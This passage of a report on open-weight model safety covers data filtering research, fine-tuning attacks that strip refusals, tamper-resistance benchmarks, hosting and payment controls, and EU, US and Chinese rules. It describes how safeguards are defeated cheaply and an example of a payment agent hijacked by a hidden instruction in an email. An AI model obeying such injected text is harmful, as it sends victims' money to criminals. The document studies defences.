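O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. A program searched every document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these words and went straight into the training data. The strict version of the filter discarded the rest. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents during the last 50 billion tokens and kept the harmless ones, such as advice to cover your cough. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing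 power as training.

When they had no list of answers to choose from, the filtered models scored no better than chance on questions about the removed material, and their general abilities did not suffer. The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly disabled the comparison safeguard. An operator who fine-tunes a filtered model on invoices is therefore unlikely to undo the filter by accident.

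A determined attacker could afford much more than 10,000 steps. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens calculations, or 1.2 × 10¹⁹ for 10,000 steps of this attack. One H200 processor running at 40% of its peak speed would need about nine hours, which would cost around $40 at Datasaur's price. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be a bigger obstacle than computing cost. The harmless test material they used and its questions cost its makers over $200,000, and real weapons knowledge should be harder to collect.

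The filter failed when the researchers supplied the missing facts. They wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper, and put the summary in the prompt. The filtered models then answered well, because they could still read and reason about a text they had never seen. This is a serious weakness for agents, because an agent with a search tool can find a paper and add it to its own prompt without anyone retraining the weights. A self-hosting operator can connect any search tool.

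A second safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's activations when a forbidden subject comes up. It stopped the filtered models from using the summaries, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with the summaries.

Filtering may still slow such an agent down. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at searching the web for answers in their own field, and that the same could be true of models, though nobody had tested this on large models when they wrote. A search tool also can't find laboratory know-how that nobody has published.

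### Stronger filters

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens from training data instead of whole documents, so a biology article could lose a medical phrase and keep the rest. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, since models small enough for their budget can't do anything dangerous. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better as the models grew. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions.

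Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, put some of the removed documents to use. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered text, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical text. In simplified form, the two steps are

ordinary text: new weights = weights − η × gradient

medical text: new weights = weights + c × η × gradient

where the gradient is the direction in which the prediction error grows fastest, η is the size of the step, and c is 3 or 5. The first step makes the model better at predicting ordinary text, and the second makes it worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one. Compared with filtering alone, suppression raised the number 3 times in a model with 113 million parameters and 20 times in one with about a billion.

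The larger model gave way after only 2.1 million tokens, which an H200 would process in about half a minute. The increase with model size is therefore more interesting than the absolute number, but testing whether it continues would require repeating the experiment on a much larger model.

### Training that resists tampering

Developers have also tried giving finished models further training so that later fine-tuning does not remove their refusals. Casper and colleagues found that the inventors of such methods often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples or steps, but other researchers needed at most several hundred steps to defeat them.

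*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, against the same nine kinds of attack, and searched for the best settings of each attack. A judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and convincing help. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model scored at least 0.74 under at least one attack. The search covered models of up to 8 billion parameters, but a single attack with 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B to 0.93.

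One defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But the defended model answered only 18% of the general questions correctly, compared with about 45% before, so few people would want to use it. Another defence, Booster, did little against a full-strength attack, but it cut the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attacker used at most 64 steps and only 2% of the data was harmful. Such a defence might stop an operator from damaging refusals by accident. The benchmark tested only refusals, so its results don't contradict the better record of filtering.

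### Cyber skill and coding skill

Filtering is much harder to apply to cyberattacks, because most of the skill involved is ordinary programming. Suppose a program crashes when someone types a very long name. To repair it, a programmer must work out which part of the computer's memory the extra letters overwrite. An attacker needs to know the same thing to choose letters that make the computer run a command. A developer who removed every text about memory errors would get a poor coding agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses coding as its example of a skill developers have commercial reasons to keep.

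A developer could still leave descriptions of real attacks out of the training data. But models also learn by practice. Training GLM-5.3 to find flaws also made it better at exploiting them, so reinforcement learning on code might restore much of the knowledge that filtering had removed.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method that offers some hope. In an 800-million-parameter model, it isolated knowledge of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, from what the model learned from web text and code. With tiered release, a developer could publish the model without its cybersecurity part and give the whole model to verified defenders. But a model that small can't carry out a long attack, so the experiment tested only whether security knowledge can be separated from other knowledge. It is unknown whether the method could remove hacking ability from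 a capable coding agent, and Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive skill as an open problem.

Filtering also seems to do little to prevent habits such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which don't depend on precise facts. Even for factual knowledge, filtering doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one form of it was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

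### Companies that distribute and run models

Once a developer has published the weights, three kinds of company may still handle them or supply the machines.

| Company | What it can see | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Download platform, such as Hugging Face | The files, who uploaded them and, if it requires a login, who downloaded them | To carry a model or give someone access |
| Hosting company | Requests, outputs and the customer's account | A request or a customer |
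| Seller of computing power | The customer's account, the processors and hours, and the amount of network traffic | A customer, including one whose server is already running |

Platforms openly host many altered models. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper told the audience to search Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals someone has removed. The search returns about 7,000 models. Not all of them break the site's rules, and a security researcher may want one. But platforms struggle to find those that break the rules, because uploaders can give a file any name and running thousands of models to test them is expensive.

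Researchers can sometimes work out a model's ancestry by comparing its weights with those of known models. AISI thinks these methods could be useful even though people can evade them with some effort. It considers getting platforms to build them in the main difficulty. A platform that did so could trace the descendants of a faulty model and warn the people who had downloaded them. It couldn't stop people from exchanging files directly, or from downloading the original model and removing its refusals themselves.

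Hosting companies can do far more. Servers are so expensive that many operators rent the largest models, often from the laboratory that made them, as Hadley (2026) notes. These operators' requests pass through the host, which could check who its customers are and look for misuse. If it noticed the same investment scam in a hundred accounts, it could close them all.

Many customers choose a host because it promises not to keep their data. A host that stores nothing can still block a request as it arrives, but it can't review past conversations if the police contact it. Criminals can also choose a host that doesn't check its customers, unless the law requires every host to do so.

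Sellers of computing power usually can't see what runs on their machines. To them, the nine-hour attack on the filtered biology model would look like any other small job, and a server running GLM-5.2 for a scammer looks the same as one running it for a law firm. Someone who rented hundreds of servers would stand out more. Sellers can help most after a victim or an investigator reports a server's address, because they can then shut the server down and preserve the evidence on its disks.

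None of these companies would see a criminal running a small model at home, but together they can make large-scale misuse riskier and more expensive, especially with the biggest models.

### Checks where the agent acts

A self-hosted agent still needs other people's services to accomplish much. The providers of those services can ask whom the agent works for, whichever model it runs on.

In one method, the joinery firm would keep a private digital key in its harness and give the matching public key to its bank. The harness would sign each request with the private key, and the bank would use the public key to check that the request came from the firm's agent and that nobody had changed it on the way. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for websites, works like this, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has used it. Because the harness produces the signature, the method works equally well with open and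 closed models.

A bank can use an identifier to find out who is responsible for a request, but not whether the request is safe. If a criminal hijacks the invoice agent, the harness will still put a valid signature on the payment to the criminal. Criminals can also run agents that don't sign anything and pretend to be people. A website could turn away every visitor without a signature, but it would lose customers who browse for themselves unless they also proved who they were. Identifiers are therefore more practical for payments, where customers already identify themselves, than for reading public web pages.

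Payment services can limit what the signature permits. In September 2025 Google proposed a system in which the user signs a mandate, a digital record of what the agent may buy. For an invoice, the owner could sign a mandate for "£1,840 to the timber merchant's saved account". If a hijacked agent tried to send the money elsewhere, the payment service would reject the payment, even if the harness had let it through. The owner would have to read each mandate before signing, which would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

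British banks already compare the name on a payment with the name on the receiving account and send a warning if they differ. The warning protects the joinery firm only if the harness then stops the payment, because an agent that believes the merchant has changed banks might confirm it anyway. The owner's telephone call covers cases the name check misses, such as when a criminal has opened an account in a similar name.

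Incident reports could help other operators. A provider of a closed model can search its own logs for similar failures, but nobody can search the logs of thousands of firms that run a model themselves. A useful report of the joinery firm's hijacking would include the hidden line, the exact version of the weights, any fine-tuning, the harness and its permissions, and the check that was missing. Other firms with the same model could then test the line on their own agents. Reports will reveal more about accidents and hijackings than about deliberate misuse, because a firm can easily name the model it runs, while investigators usually can't identify the model behind a criminal's agent.

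### The EU AI Act and open-weight models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems built with them. The developer of a general-purpose model normally has to give documentation to companies that build on the model and, on request, to regulators. The developer must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties if the developer publishes the weights and describes the architecture and how to use the model. The licence must also let people use, change and share the model freely. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it limits the number of users or requires a separate commercial agreement for certain uses. DeepSeek V4-Pro's MIT licence therefore qualifies, but Kimi K3's probably doesn't, because large hosting companies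 need an agreement with Moonshot.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. For example, a model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token and trains on 50 trillion tokens needs

6 × 40 billion × 50 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵

and is over the line. Its developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since 2 August 2026. The testing duty could matter a great deal for open weights. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harmful purposes before release. But the Commission would find it harder to collect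 a fine from a developer with no business in Europe, and even a successful case would not bring the weights back.

Someone who modifies a model can become its provider, the Act's term for the party with the developer's duties. Under the guidelines, this happens when the modification takes more than one third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out that figure, the limit for an ordinary general-purpose model is one third of 10²³ calculations. If the joinery firm fine-tunes Qwen3.8-27B on 10 million tokens of invoices, it uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ calculations. That is roughly 1/20,000 of the fallback limit, so the firm doesn't take on the duties of a model provider.

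This is sensible for the joinery firm, but the rule measures how much training someone did, not what the training changed. Removing all of a model's refusals takes only a few minutes of fine-tuning, so a person who does this stays far below the limit even if they publish the result for anyone to download.

### What the Act asks of operators

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a deployer. Most of a deployer's duties apply when the system is high-risk, and EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

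Suppose the joinery firm opens a workshop in Dublin and uses its agent there. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes choosing between job applicants but not paying suppliers. If the firm asked the same agent to sort applications for a carpenter's job, then from December 2027 it would have to appoint a competent person to oversee the agent, follow the system's instructions for use, tell affected workers and applicants about its use, and keep the logs under its control, which with self-hosting means all of them, for at least six months.

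A firm that builds its own agent from downloaded weights may also be the provider of the finished system, though not of the model. The provider of a high-risk system has heavier duties, including managing risks, writing technical documentation and checking before use that the system meets the rules. A joinery firm would probably do better to buy a recruitment system from a company that has already done this work.

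Some duties already apply. For example, if the agent writes to suppliers by itself, whoever built it must make sure the suppliers know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.

### American and Chinese policy

American policy starts from a June executive order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the order allows the government access to certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed the main AI companies a framework for testing models. Under the framework, the White House asks developers to submit closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities but exempts American open-weight models. People who knew the plan told reporters that an exempt model might still face review later if its abilities increased sharply.

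Submission is voluntary in name, but some companies think releasing a model without submitting it first would be risky. The title of an article by Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions* calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. By mid-October the government had not published the framework, so outsiders couldn't check which models it covered.

The US government has been more hostile to Chinese open-weight models. In July, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a White House official accused the company of covertly training on the outputs of American models. Uren reports that the Treasury secretary then threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. Listing would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology, but would not by itself forbid American firms to run weights they had already downloaded. *Washington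 Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had listed no Chinese developer over these accusations. It describes narrower measures, including bans on government purchases and support for American open-weight models. That support has limits, since *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) found open-weight AI missing from the White House's list of 15 critical technologies.

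China proposed its own controls on 16 October. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). The main targets are top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover running a restricted model on servers abroad but not selling access to it over the internet.

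Chinese companies can still publish weights. On 22 October an account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, less than three weeks after China released draft export controls. The final rules could be stricter for models like GLM-5.3. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities. The effect on these models depends largely on whether officials apply these terms to general coding models that can also write attacks.

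| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | AI Act, partly in force | Unpublished testing framework, nominally voluntary | Draft export controls, with registration in the meantime |
| Domestic open-weight models | Fewer duties, unless the model has systemic risk | Outside the framework for now | Registration before certain releases abroad |
| Closed models | Full duties | Tests before release for the most capable | Online access from abroad stays outside the controls |

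The American framework tests models that their providers can still correct after release and omits open-weight models, which nobody can recall. China's draft does the reverse, but its purpose is to keep valuable technology from rivals, and registering a model doesn't show that anyone has tested it for safety. Of the three, only the EU has a public legal requirement to test the most capable open-weight models for danger. No export rule can affect the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

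### Who pays for a wrongful payment

Suppose the hidden line in the email causes the agent at the firm's British office to send £1,840 to a criminal. The firm runs Qwen3.8-27B on its own computer, and a local consultant set up the harness. The firm still owes the timber merchant the full amount, because paying a thief doesn't settle the merchant's invoice. The general position in English law is fairly clear, though the exact outcome would depend on the contracts and on questions few courts have considered.

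The firm would first ask its bank for a refund. The agent used a key that the firm had given it, so the bank would probably treat the payment as authorised. British banks must normally reimburse victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000, but the only businesses the scheme covers are those with fewer than ten staff, and the joinery firm has a dozen. Even a smaller firm might have to argue that the scheme applies when the criminal deceived a program rather than a person.

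A claim against the consultant is more promising. Someone who sells a service must carry it out with reasonable care, and a competent consultant should probably have required a check on new account numbers. But the contract may limit how much the consultant has to pay, and the consultant could reply that the owner asked for the check to be removed.

The firm is unlikely to recover anything from Alibaba. Open licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 disclaim liability, and English courts rarely award damages for purely financial loss when the parties have no contract or close relationship. If the firm had fine-tuned the model, Alibaba could also argue that this had made it easier to deceive. Customers of closed models have a contract with the provider, but it usually limits liability too, often to about what the customer has paid. The firm therefore loses less legal protection by self-hosting than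 it might expect.

New EU rules on defective products would not help either. They treat software as a product and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. People can claim under them for injury, damaged property and lost data, but a business cannot claim for lost money. The rules also exclude open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A visitor injured by the firm's robot arm in Dublin would be in a much stronger position, and could also rely on machinery safety rules.

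If the agent had instead paid the merchant twice, the firm could ask for the second £1,840 back. English law normally requires someone who receives money by mistake to return it.

Sometimes the victim is outside the firm. If the hijacked agent emailed the customer list to a criminal, the firm would be responsible for the personal data and would usually have to tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours. It could not avoid responsibility by blaming the agent. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

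China's highest court has given more attention to the developer's role. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, summarises a recent opinion under which a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault, and harm alone does not prove fault. The standard is stricter for robots. According to the official commentary, greater autonomy increases the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. If the joinery firm were in China, it might therefore have a somewhat better case against a developer that knew its agent model obeyed instructions in emails and released it without a warning. The firm would still have to prove what the developer knew, and the court would probably ask why the firm had let the agent pay a new account without a telephone call to check.
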